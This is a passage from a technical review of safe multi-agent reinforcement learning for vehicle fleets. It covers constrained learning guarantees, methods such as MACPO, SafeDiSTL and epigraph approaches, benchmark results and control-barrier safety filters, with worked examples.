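Chen and colleagues calculated how much data the primal-dual algorithm needs, given its duality gap. They assume that there is a finite number of states, that every car sees the full state, and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. To bring the error down to ε, the algorithm needs about ε⁻² price updates. Each update requires solving a new cooperative learning problem, which takes about ε⁻³ ln(1/ε) samples, so the total is:

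$$O\!\left(\varepsilon^{-5}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Halving the error ε therefore takes more than 32 times as much data. With enough data for a given ε, the reward is within ε of the best that independent cars can achieve within the limits. The violations, each multiplied by the largest penalty weight the algorithm allows for that limit, total at most ε plus twice the duality gap. More data reduces ε but not the gap. In the two-shuttle example, the bound would allow weighted violations of up to 1.5 even if ε were zero.

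The theorem's bound on violations seems too strong, however. It implies that the average violation of the individual policies the algorithm produces should approach zero, but the merge example from the first section contradicts this. With one controller for both cars, the example has no duality gap. The Lagrange multiplier settles near 2, and a quarter of the algorithm's policies squeeze in every time while the rest never do. Each policy that squeezes in exceeds the limit by 1.5 seconds, so the average violation is 0.375 seconds however long the algorithm runs.

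The proof compares the algorithm's prices with a second set that must stay fixed throughout, but it chooses a different second set for each policy. With a fixed set, the argument supports only the weaker result that the *average* of the policies' costs exceeds the limits by no more than the stated amount. As with the shuttles, a single policy drawn at random can still break the limit every time.

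### Guarantees without prices

Chen and colleagues' other method, which corrects a violated limit whenever it finds one and otherwise improves the reward, needs about ε⁻⁴ samples for an error of ε, so halving ε takes 16 times as much data. The method avoids the duality gap but has a different residual error, which depends on how closely the combined effect of the cars' actions matches the sum of their separate effects.

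The advantage of an action is the difference between its expected total and the policy's average. The method updates each car using that car's own advantage, which it calculates with the other cars following their current policies. If *A*ₖ is the advantage of a joint action for safety score *k*, and *A*ₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the advantage of car *m*'s part in it, the advantage gap is the largest possible difference between the whole and the sum of the parts:

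$$\zeta_k=\sup_{\pi,s,a}\Big|A_k(\pi;s,a)-\sum_{m}A_k^{(m)}(\pi;s,a^{(m)})\Big|$$

In the traffic-gap example, suppose there is a cost of 1 if both cars enter, and neither ever enters under the current policy. Either car could enter alone at no cost, so each car's individual advantage for entering is 0. The joint advantage of both entering is 1, while the individual advantages add up to 0, so ζ is 1. Entering looks harmless in each car's data, but it is harmless only while the other car stays out.

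The guarantee allows a residual violation proportional to ζ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Each step scores at most 1, so no discounted total can exceed 1/(1 − γ). When ζ is 1, the theorem allows a violation larger than any that could occur, so it guarantees nothing. The method can do better than the theorem guarantees. In the two-shuttle example the advantage gap is just as large, but Chen and colleagues proved separately that the method comes close to the best independent policy.

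If the cars affect one another only through limits on average use, as with the chargers, both the advantage gap and the duality gap are zero. Both guarantees are therefore strongest where the cars interact least, and weakest for collisions.

### Learning one car at a time

Neither of these methods promises safety during training. Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints during training as well as after deployment, which is much harder because a program normally learns what is dangerous by trying it. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give a method with such a guarantee for several agents. It works as follows:

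1. The cars start with a joint policy that is known to meet the limit.
2. Each car in turn looks for a better policy of its own, while the others keep theirs fixed. It may consider only policies that keep the whole fleet within the limit.
3. The cars test each proposal and estimate how much it would gain.
4. The car with the largest gain adopts its new policy, and the others keep their old ones.
5. The cars repeat this until no proposal gains more than a set tolerance.

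Each car learns while the other cars' policies stay fixed, which removes the non-stationarity. The method must also end, because each accepted change raises the shared reward by at least a minimum amount and the reward can't rise forever. Every accepted policy has to meet the safety limit fully, because a method that tolerated small violations could get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit.

Alatur and colleagues prove two bounds. The first assumes a generative model, a simulator that can start from any situation and sample what happens next. The second assumes that the cars can learn only by driving and that every policy they try must meet the limit. The table compares these bounds with those of Chen and colleagues.

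| Method | Data for error ε | Data for a tenth of the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (Chen and colleagues) | ε⁻⁵ ln(1/ε) | Over 100,000 times as much | Near-best reward, violations up to twice the duality gap |
| No prices (Chen and colleagues) | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 times | Residual error from the advantage gap |
| One car at a time, with a simulator (Alatur and colleagues) | ε⁻³ | 1,000 times | Nash policy within the limit |
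| One car at a time, safe exploration (Alatur and colleagues) | ε⁻⁵ | 100,000 times | Nash policy within the limit, safe during training |

Safe exploration therefore requires a lot of data. The bound also grows with the tenth power of the number of steps in a trip, so doubling the trip length multiplies it by 1,024. The number of actions matters much less, because the bound depends on the sum of the cars' individual action counts, not on the number of joint actions. However, the bound also grows with the square of the number of joint states. Ten cars with 100 possible positions each have 10²⁰ joint states, far too many for any fleet to visit.

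The testing in step 3 takes many trips even without this. Suppose ten cars make 60 decisions per trip, each worth a reward between 0 and 1, and the operator accepts an error of 1 in the total reward with a 5% chance of failure. The theorem requires about 1.7 million trips per policy and allows up to 2,400 rounds with 11 policies to test in each, or about 46 billion trips. These are upper bounds, and learning may be much faster in practice. They are more useful for showing how the need for data grows than for predicting how much a particular fleet will need.

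The guarantee also requires the cars to start with a safe joint policy. For safe exploration, each car must also have, in every round, a policy that stays within the limit by some margin. If there is only one limit, planners can find a safe starting policy by ignoring the reward and minimising the quantity being limited, which for a taxi fleet might mean keeping the cars parked.

"Safe" also has a limited meaning here, because the safety limit applies to the average across runs. In Alatur and colleagues' test, two agents crossing a grid of 16 squares were allowed to collide in up to one run in ten on average, and the learned policies collided that often.

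*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) observes that constrained learning programs that explore too little tend to become safe but bad at their task. The problem is worse in teams, because their members have to try unfamiliar combinations of actions to discover how to cooperate. To counter this, the paper's method encourages more varied behaviour during training.

### When no car can improve alone

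Alatur and colleagues' method reaches an approximate Nash policy, where no car can gain more than the tolerance by changing only its own policy while staying within the limit. They acknowledge that this may not be the best joint policy.

Suppose cars A and B want to use a pick-up bay with room for one car. The fleet earns 1 when A uses the bay and 3 when B does, because more passengers are waiting for B. Both cars may be in the bay at once on at most 1% of occasions. If the starting policy always gives the bay to A, B can enter only 1% of the time, which raises the average reward to 1.03. Neither car can then improve the result alone, because B would break the limit by entering more often and A would lower the reward by using the bay less often. The best independent policy always gives the bay to B and lets A enter 1% of the time, for a reward of 3.01.

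To reach the better policy, A has to leave the bay and B has to enter it in the same change, but the method changes only one policy at a time. If both cars start outside the bay, the method finds the better policy because B has more to gain and goes first. An operator could therefore run the method from several safe starting policies and keep the best result, though this multiplies the data needed.

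*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) relaxes the need to take turns. In its proposed methods, each agent updates its own strategy using local gradients, which give the direction in which a small change would help most. The paper covers potential games with shared constraints, including cooperative games. But its setting is deterministic, so the result gives no estimate of how much noisy driving data a fleet would need, and the methods still aim for a Nash equilibrium.

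### Treating a large fleet as a crowd

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of cars, but a very large fleet can be easier to describe than a medium-sized one. In a mean-field approximation, each car responds to the distribution of the whole fleet, such as the share of cars in each zone, rather than to individual cars. The planner then models one representative car in an infinite fleet.

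Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, extend this idea to fleets with a limit on average cost. They assume that the cars are identical and affect one another only through the distributions of states and actions. For *N* cars, each with |*X*| states and |*U*| actions, the error is of the order of:

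$$e=\frac{\sqrt{|X|}+\sqrt{|U|}}{\sqrt N}$$

With 200 states and three actions, as in the earlier charging example, *e* is about 1.6 for 100 cars, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.16 for 10,000. The actual error is *e* times a constant that depends on the problem, so these figures show only how the error shrinks as the fleet grows. Halving the error takes four times as many cars. The survey *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same 1/√*N* rate for averages over the agents. It also covers random shocks that affect all agents together, such as cold weather that affects every car's battery.

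A policy that just meets the limit in an infinite fleet might break it in a real one. Mondal and colleagues therefore tighten the limit by an amount that shrinks as the fleet grows, much as de Nijs lowers the number of chargers a planner may use. Their learning algorithm needs about *e*⁻⁶ samples to reach an error of order *e*. With a fleet ten times as large, the error can be about a third as big, but reaching it takes 1,000 times as much data.

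The theorem applies only if the cars react weakly enough to the rest of the fleet. The discount factor times a number that starts at 1 and increases with the strength of these reactions must be below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that number can be at most about 1.01, so the cars can react only very weakly.

One step of the proof is also doubtful. It assumes that the best reward is a concave function of the limit, based on a cited result for a single decision-maker. This isn't true in the depot example at the end of the previous section, where two identical shuttles choose independently. The best reward is 1 when the shuttles may use no road space and 2 when they may use a full unit, so concavity would require at least 1.25 at a quarter of a unit, but the best they can do there is 1. The approximation may still be good for many fleets, but the proof doesn't cover cases like this. Mondal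 and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated firms investing in product quality, and the error fell as the number of firms grew.

### Who is near whom

A mean-field model can't represent which cars are close to each other. Suppose 100 cars are waiting at 50 junctions, two at each, and half of the cars go. If one car goes at every junction, there are no conflicts. If both cars go at 25 junctions and neither goes at the other 25, there are 25 conflicts. The share of cars that go is the same in both cases, so a model that uses only this share assigns them the same cost.

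If the planner included the junction and the car's intention in its state, there would be 100 possible states for 100 cars, and the first part of *e* would be √100/√100, or 1. It would stay at 1 if the number of junctions grew in proportion to the fleet. Mean-field methods therefore suit limits on chargers or on the number of cars in a zone much better than limits on collisions.

Some of the sharpest recent bounds still have this weakness. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) study a central agent that observes only *k* of *n* identical local agents at each step, like a dispatcher who checks a random sample of taxis. Their method learns an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of about 1/√*k*. If *k* grows only logarithmically with *n*, the data needed grow very slowly with fleet size.

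For 10,000 taxis, the logarithm is about 9, which gives an error of about a third before constants. The data needed can still be enormous, because the bound rises steeply with the number of states per taxi. With ten states per taxi and a sample of nine taxis, the part of the bound that depends on these two numbers exceeds 10¹⁵. The model has no safety constraints, and the taxis affect one another only through the dispatcher. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends subsampling to non-identical agents.

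A coordination graph links only the agents that directly affect one another, which preserves the detail of their local interactions. It also reduces the number of joint actions a program has to compare. If 100 cars with five possible actions each form 25 separate groups of four, there are 625 joint actions per group, or 15,625 in all, instead of about 8 × 10⁶⁹ for the whole fleet.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to teams with constraints and divides the error into parts that engineers can deal with separately. The sampling error falls with the square root of the amount of data, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. The structural error comes from splitting the fleet into regions, and is zero if no agent belongs to more than one region. The coordination error comes from the algorithm that combines the agents' choices,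 and is zero if the graph has no loops. Neural networks, if used, add another error. In a city, a car between two junctions belongs to both regions and the streets form loops, so extra data would reduce the sampling error but not the structural or coordination errors.

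## How well do learning algorithms obey constraints in tests?

In recent tests, the best learning algorithms for constrained teams still broke a shared limit in a large fraction of episodes, and policies that kept within the limit more reliably often made little progress on their tasks. The guarantees in the previous section mostly apply to idealised learners with a finite number of states. For cars with continuous steering and noisy sensors, engineers train neural networks instead, and have to measure how well the networks obey the limits.

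### Training together, acting apart

Most of these programs use centralised training with decentralised execution. Each car has an actor, a neural network that turns the car's own observations into probabilities for its actions. During training there is also a critic, a network that predicts the total reward to expect from the present situation. The critic can use every car's data, because no car needs it on the road. One round of training goes as follows:

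1. The cars drive many simulated trips with their current actors, and the computer records what they observe, do and earn.
2. For each step, the computer compares what followed with the critic's prediction. The difference is an estimate of the action's advantage.
3. It adjusts the actors so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.
4. It adjusts the critic to predict better, and the cars drive again.

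MAPPO, a widely used method of this kind, limits the size of each adjustment in step 3. With a common setting, once an action's probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.36 or fallen to 0.24, moving it further in the same direction brings no gain in that round. This keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data. MAPPO maximises reward alone, so researchers use it to see what a team does when it ignores the safety constraints.

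Central training can't give a car information that it will lack on the road. At the pedestrian crossing, the critic's input includes whether someone is standing behind the van, so it can evaluate car B's decisions accurately, but B's actor still has to choose an action without that information.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian

In 2021, Shangding Gu and colleagues added constraints to this scheme with two methods, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, which newer papers still use for comparison. MAPPO-Lagrangian puts a price λ on cost. A second critic predicts the cost, and step 3 uses a combined advantage:

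$$A=A_{\text{reward}}-\lambda\,A_{\text{cost}}$$

If an action brings 4 more reward and 2 more cost than average, its combined advantage is +2 when the weight on cost, λ, is 1 and −2 when λ is 3. The program adjusts λ in the same way as the primal-dual algorithm described earlier. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) point out in *SafeDiSTL* that a finite number of such updates doesn't enforce the limit exactly. Every agent also receives the same cost signal, whichever agent caused the violation.

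Training can become unstable as the penalty weight λ rises. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the size of each policy change grows in proportion to λ. They criticise a version that penalises any violation, in which λ can only rise because safe trips do not lower it. The problem should be milder when the constraint limits the average violation, because λ can then fall again.

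### MACPO

MACPO has no price that carries over from round to round. The cars update their actors in turn, and each solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta_i}\ g_i^{\top}\Delta\theta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i+b_i^{\top}\Delta\theta_i\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta_i^{\top}H_i\,\Delta\theta_i\le\delta$$

Δθ is the change to car *i*'s network, and *g* and *b* describe how a small change affects reward and cost. The term *c* is the current cost minus the limit, so it is negative when the cost is below the limit. The last condition defines a trust region, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. *H* measures how quickly the action probabilities change, and δ is the largest change allowed.

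Taking turns prevents two cars from using the same remaining margin. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.5 seconds of closeness per merge and the present average is 0.4. If two cars each made a change that added 0.08 at the same time, the average would rise to 0.56. In MACPO, the second car starts from 0.48, so it may add only 0.02. If no change inside the trust region meets the limit, the car makes one that lowers the average.

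The theoretical version of MACPO has bounds on both reward and cost. The practical version replaces the true effects with linear approximations from sampled data, and Zheng and colleagues note that it does not guarantee that every trip stays within the cost limit.

### DeCOM

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *DeCOM*, divide the work between two networks in each car. The base policy proposes an action from the car's own observation, and the car sends this proposal to its neighbours. The perturbation policy then uses the neighbours' proposals to compute a correction, and the car carries out the sum:

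$$a_i=b_i+\lambda\,g_i(o_i,\,b_i,\,b_{\text{neighbours}})$$

In this formula, λ is a fixed scale for the correction, not a penalty weight. Training adjusts the base policy to raise the team's reward and the perturbation policy to reduce violations. It repeatedly picks the limit with the largest violation and reduces the square of the amount by which that limit is exceeded. At the merge, both cars might propose to speed up, and B's correction could make it brake instead because A has announced that it will go.

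Yang, Ding and colleagues prove that this split doesn't lower the best result a team can reach. The exchange could even raise it. Each car draws its base action at random and its neighbours see the result, so the proposals could give the cars a shared source of randomness, which independent cars lack. The drawback is that every car has to exchange messages before it can act, which MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO don't require.

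DeCOM's largest test, by far the largest in this section, had 500 agents and used about a million ride-hailing orders from Chengdu in November 2016. But DeCOM's constraints apply to expected costs averaged over the team. Such constraints are better suited to sharing chargers, as discussed in an earlier section, or limiting income inequality among drivers than to avoiding collisions.

### Epigraph methods

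The methods described so far limit an average. Epigraph methods aim for safety at every step, and they use no price. They treat the team's ordinary objective, such as total delay, as a budget *z*, and look for the smallest budget with which the cars can finish safely. For each budget, the program solves:

$$V(x,z)=\min_{\pi}\ \max\Big\{\max_{t}\,h(x_t),\ \ J(\pi)-z\Big\}$$

*h* is a safety measure that is positive when the cars are unsafe, and *J* is the total delay. *V* can be zero or less only if the cars are safe at every step and the delay fits the budget. The best safe delay is therefore the smallest *z* for which *V* is not positive. (The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph, which here means all the budgets that are large enough.)

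In the merge example, suppose waiting takes 12 seconds and always leaves a metre to spare, so its worst *h* is −1. Squeezing in takes 8 seconds but leaves the cars a metre too close, so its worst *h* is 1.

| Budget *z* | Value of waiting | Value of squeezing in | *V* (the smaller) | Safe plan within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 10 s | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 12 s | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
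| 14 s | −1 | 1 | −1 | Yes |

The answer is 12 seconds. With a budget of 8 or 10 seconds, squeezing in has the smaller value in the table, so a program with too small a budget picks the unsafe manoeuvre.

Earlier epigraph methods, including a multi-agent one from 2025, train the policy on random budgets and make each car search for the right budget as it drives. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out the budget during training instead, so the finished policy needs no search. It also allows decisions at irregular intervals. In one training run, the agents were unsafe so often at first that the budget stayed at its maximum. By episode 23,000 they stayed safe throughout, and the budget fell smoothly over each trip.

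Wang and colleagues tested the method on two or three simulated agents moving among obstacles or one another, and on simulated walking robots whose joints count as the agents. They trained with eight different sets of random numbers, called seeds, which shows how much the results depend on luck. In every scenario, the method had nearly the lowest violation rate and task cost in a comparison with MACPO, two price methods, a barrier-function method and the 2025 epigraph method. MACPO's agents often retreated into corners, where they broke no limits but made no progress.

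When Wang and colleagues deliberately set the budget too low, violations rose sharply for a small reduction in cost, which is consistent with the merge table. Small random disturbances barely affected the method, but large ones led to unstable or failed policies. That is a concern for cars, since rain and worn tyres also make a vehicle respond differently from its model.

### Splitting a shared violation

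SafeDiSTL keeps the penalty but changes which robots receive it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. Instead, one robot should push the load sideways while the other two keep going.

To split the cost between time steps, the program first measures each violation with signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that hold over time. For the rule "the load never touches an obstacle", the margin is negative when the robots break the rule, and the worst margin of the trip determines the total cost. Each step adds cost only if the violation exceeds its previous peak, and only by the excess. If the violation measures 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 metres at four successive steps, the costs are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the peak of 0.6.

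The program then uses the simulator's equations of motion to calculate how strongly each robot's action at that step affected the worst margin. If *z* is this sensitivity (not the budget of the epigraph methods), Δ*c* the charge and *N* the number of robots, robot *i* pays:

$$\tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}$$

With sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, a penalty of 0.3 becomes 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, which still average 0.3. λ still responds to the undivided cost, so splitting it doesn't relax the limit.

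The sensitivity has a size but no direction, so a robot that pushes hard away from the obstacle can receive as large a share as one that pushes towards it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method relies on a simulator whose equations the program can differentiate. Penalising only peaks also means that two cars that are a metre too close for one second receive the same penalty as two that stay a metre too close for 40 seconds.

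### SafeDiSTL's scores

In the navigation task, four agents must pass through two gaps between obstacles to reach a shared destination, staying close enough to keep radio contact throughout. Zheng and colleagues trained each method with six seeds and tested every resulting policy on the same 128 episodes.

| Method | Reached the goal | Kept the constraint | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 51% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
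| MACPO | 12% | 31% | 4% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 53% | 57% | 33% |
| SafeDiSTL | 72% | 55% | 44% |

The difference between 57% and 55% is well within the variation between seeds. SafeDiSTL's 11-point lead in doing both is larger than that variation and looks real, but the algorithm still failed to do both in more than half of the episodes. "Safe" also has a narrow meaning here, because an agent can bump into an obstacle without breaking the constraint as long as the group stays in contact.

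In the second task, three agents must push a package to a goal without letting it touch an obstacle. The table gives the share of episodes in which they succeeded without contact.

| Obstacles | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 0% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

SafeDiSTL kept the package clear in 82% of episodes with one obstacle, but in only 17% with three. The methods rank in much the same order as obstacles are added, but none of them performs well in a moderately cluttered scene.

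In the traffic task, the agents are six controllers around a city centre. Each represents a district and decides how quickly traffic bound for the other districts may enter. The centre may hold at most about 8,786 vehicles, because with more than that, congestion cuts the flow to less than one vehicle per second. Each episode covers two hours. The table shows results relative to MAPPO, including two variants of SafeDiSTL that divide the cost equally.

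| Method | Trips completed | Time over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 100% | 100% |
| MACPO | 47.6% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Equal shares | 78.6% | 0.5% |
| Equal shares, price updated by Adam | 100.2% | 100% |

Equal shares did at least as well as shares by influence, so the splitting method can't explain SafeDiSTL's lead in this task. The lead probably comes from assigning a cost only to new peaks, since equal shares with an ordinary cost at every step completed only 38.8% as many trips as MAPPO. All six controllers feed the same centre, so their influence may differ little. The splitting method did matter in the other two tasks, where the agents need to do different things. With one obstacle, the best equal-share variant delivered the package safely in 5.6% of episodes, compared with 35.6% for SafeDiSTL.

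The last row differs from the one above only in how the program adjusts the penalty for breaking the limit. It uses Adam, a standard optimisation method that rescales each adjustment, and in this task the resulting policy obeyed the limit no better than MAPPO's. A fleet operator could easily make such a change without expecting it to affect safety.

The comparison with the older methods is slightly uneven. In navigation and transport, SafeDiSTL and MAPPO train one network for all the agents, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train a separate one for each. A shared network learns from all the agents' experience, which may account for part of SafeDiSTL's lead.

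### Tests with cars

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method called IP3O on groups of simulated cars. Other penalty methods react only once the policy breaks the limit, which makes training unstable near the boundary. IP3O uses a penalty that changes gradually. If *x* is the cost minus the limit, the penalty before weighting is:

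$$P(x)=\begin{cases}x & x\ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & x<0\end{cases}$$

Below the limit, the penalty is negative, so it acts as a small bonus for staying clear of the boundary. The bonus levels off at α, so extra caution adds little reward.

Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that a large enough weight on this penalty leads to the same solution as the original limit. The merge example contradicts it. With a weight of 20 and α at 0.1, both values from their experiments, the best policy squeezes in at about 13% of merges when the limit allows 25%, and uses only 0.27 of the permitted 0.5 seconds of closeness. The policy is thus more cautious than the limit requires, and Hazra and colleagues remark that the bonus can reduce the achievable reward.

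Hazra and colleagues ran their multi-agent tests in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with ten cars at an unsignalled junction and ten in a car park. Each car had its own simulated lidar, which measures distances to nearby objects with laser beams. Their method's collective reward was comparable to that of MAPPO and MAP3O, an earlier penalty method. They give no crash rate for these tests, although the constraint is meant to prevent crashes. A car that crashes drops out and stops earning reward, so a huge difference in crashes is unlikely when rewards are similar, but faster driving could make up for the reward lost in a few extra crashes.

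Yang, Chen and colleagues tested an epigraph method on one connected car, which receives obstacle locations from other vehicles and roadside units. Their vehicle-in-the-loop tests combined real vehicle hardware with simulated traffic. The six scenarios covered lane changes, overtaking and junctions, each with one stationary and one moving vehicle. The epigraph method stayed safe in all six. PPO-Lagrangian, a single-agent price method, stayed safe in two. Another price method and a controller that doesn't learn each stayed safe in four.

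In two of the scenarios, PPO-Lagrangian also had the lowest tracking cost, because it followed its reference path straight into a stationary vehicle. Tracking cost measures only how closely each car keeps to its path and speed.

The evidence for the epigraph method is encouraging but limited. Yang, Chen and colleagues trained each learning method once and compared the methods on one trial in each of six scenarios. A controller that fails one trial in ten would still have a 53% chance of passing all six. They also assumed that no message is late or lost, which was not true in the radio tests described earlier.

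### Average costs and clean episodes

Several of these methods train under a limit on an average, but researchers then score them by the share of episodes with no violations. The first section showed how much these two standards can differ, so an algorithm with a low score may still have solved the problem it was given.

A stricter cost can reduce constraint violations, but it may also make agents less likely to reach their goals. In the navigation task, one equal-share variant with a cost at every step satisfied the constraint in 90% of episodes but reached the goal in only 13%.

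The number of test episodes also limits how low a failure rate a test can establish. Wang and colleagues measured violation rates over 100 episodes. By the rule of three in the previous section, even a run with no violations would show only that the rate is below about 3%. SafeDiSTL's test used 768 navigation episodes per method, which is enough to measure a failure rate near one half but too few to establish a rate of one in 1,000.

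Apart from DeCOM's 500 agents, the teams had at most ten members. The traffic task involves thousands of vehicles but models them as flows between districts, so it doesn't simulate collisions between cars. The scores also measure policies only after training. The SafeDiSTL policies trained for 15 to 20 million simulated steps, with no guarantee that the agents would stay within the limits during that time.

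### Do the benchmarks need partial observability?

A self-driving car has to remember what it can no longer see and infer what information other cars have. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined whether popular benchmarks for cooperative learning require these abilities. They trained standard algorithms, with and without memory, on 37 scenarios using ten random seeds. The scenarios came from simple particle worlds, combat and cooking games, the card game Hanabi and simulated robots.

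Memory gave a statistically reliable improvement in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. The trained agents' actions depended to some extent on past observations in every scenario, but in most scenarios an agent that reacted only to its latest observation scored about as well.

Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's private information helps to predict what another does. To rule out chance patterns, they compared each measurement with data in which they had shuffled the agents' actions. Private information helped in 26 scenarios. The measure seems to detect what it should, since it found an effect in one of five layouts of the original cooking game, where everyone sees the whole kitchen, and in nine of eleven in a newer version that hides some information from teammates. Only the particle worlds met all the criteria for memory, private information and coordination in every scenario,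 and there were only three of those.

These results show what particular algorithms learned, which may differ from what a task requires. Although Hanabi is a standard test of reasoning with hidden information, memory brought no reliable gain there because the algorithms did not use it well. A stronger algorithm might benefit from memory in more of the 37 scenarios.

Tessera and colleagues did not study constraints, but their question also applies to the constrained tests. In SafeDiSTL's package task, each agent observes the package, every obstacle, and both teammates' positions and speeds, so almost nothing is hidden. In the navigation task, agents know where all the obstacles are and receive their teammates' positions by message. The policies in both tasks have no memory. The policies of Wang and colleagues have none either, although one of their tasks, in which agents spread out over several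 landmarks, closely resembles a particle world where Tessera and colleagues found that memory helped.

The MetaDrive test comes closest to the pedestrian crossing with the parked van. Its cars rely on their own lidar, and their networks have memory. But without a crash rate, we can't tell how well the cars dealt with what they couldn't see.

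## Can a check on every action guarantee safety?

A safety filter is a program that corrects a learned policy's dangerous actions before the cars carry them out. With a filter, even a policy that breaks its limits in half of its test runs could drive safely. At each step, the policy proposes an acceleration and a steering rate for every car, and the filter uses an optimiser to find the nearest controls that keep every safety margin at zero or above. If the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

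### One step of a filter

Each limit has a margin *h*. For two cars, it is the gap between them minus the smallest gap allowed, and for a lane it is the distance to the edge minus a small clearance. The filter permits only controls that satisfy this condition for every margin:

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

A margin used in this way is a control barrier function. With α at 1, the margin only has to stay at zero or above. With α at 0.1, it may shrink by at most a tenth of its current value per step, so a car has to approach more slowly as it gets closer. If the condition holds at every step, a margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative.

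Suppose car B is behind car A with a margin of 10 m and is closing at 9.8 m/s. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, α is 0.1, and each new acceleration changes the speed at once. The policy would have B accelerate at 3 m/s² while A keeps its speed. The closing speed would rise to 10.1 m/s and the margin would fall to 8.99 m, just below the 9 m minimum. If the filter can change only B's controls, it reduces B's acceleration to 2 m/s².

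A filter for both cars solves one problem for all the controls *u* together:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the condition on every margin and the limits on braking and steering}$$

Here the smallest total change is to let B accelerate at 2.5 m/s² and have A speed up at 0.5 m/s². The margin is again exactly 9 m after the step.

### When no action is permitted

The condition checks only one step ahead, so it can allow a car to reach a position where it can no longer stop in time. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary one and can brake at 6 m/s², as in the earlier examples. It covers 1.5 m per step. With α at 0.2, the filter lets it keep its speed until the margin is 7.5 m. One step later the margin is 6 m and may shrink by at most 1.2 m, but the car moves 1.44 m even at full braking, so no permitted action is left. The car needed 18.75 m to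 stop, and it will use up the margin while still travelling at about 12 m/s.

A smaller α makes the filter brake earlier. With α at 0.04, braking starts at 37.5 m, and full braking is always enough for this car. But 37.5 m is twice the distance the car needs to stop, and a car travelling at 30 m/s would still reach a point where the filter permits no action.

Two limits can also conflict. If the car ahead is slowing down, keeping the margin to it may require braking at 3 m/s² or harder, while keeping the margin to a car close behind may allow no more than 2 m/s². Steering away might satisfy both limits, unless the lane edge is too near. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that such conflicts can mean that the filter has a solution in only some of the system's possible states. For linear systems, which do not include a car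 that steers, it gives a way to certify in advance a region where a solution always exists.

### Keeping an emergency stop available

To avoid running out of permitted actions, a filter needs recursive feasibility, like the short-horizon planners described earlier: taking a permitted action must always leave another one for the next step. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, achieve this by checking a complete emergency stop at every step:

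1. Each car broadcasts its position, heading, speed, steering angle and route.
2. The filter predicts what would happen if all the cars braked as hard as they could from now on, while steering along the middle of their routes.
3. For each limit, it finds the smallest margin anywhere in that prediction, called the backup value *B*.
4. It permits a control only if the backup value after the next step will be at least 1 − α times the present one.

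$$B(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,B(x_t)$$

If every present margin and every backup value is zero or above, full braking is permitted, because it carries out the predicted stop, and the smallest margin in the rest of that stop can't be lower than the smallest in the whole stop. Any other permitted control also leaves every backup value at zero or above, so full braking will be permitted again at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later one. The limits can't conflict, since full braking satisfies all of them. In the example of a car caught between two others, all three would brake together.

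For the car approaching a stationary one, the backup value is the margin minus the 18.75 m stopping distance. With α at 0.2, the filter now starts to slow the car when the margin is about 26 m, instead of 7.5 m. The prediction covers 27 steps, or 2.7 seconds, by which time the car will have stopped.

The optimiser works with approximations of these conditions, so its answer may be slightly wrong. The filter tests each answer against the exact conditions and tries up to three times to repair one that fails. If every attempt fails, the car brakes. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the optimiser or the learned policy.

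Xu and colleagues also calculate the margins from the cars' rectangular outlines. Many other filters treat a car as a disc, which takes up more of the lane.

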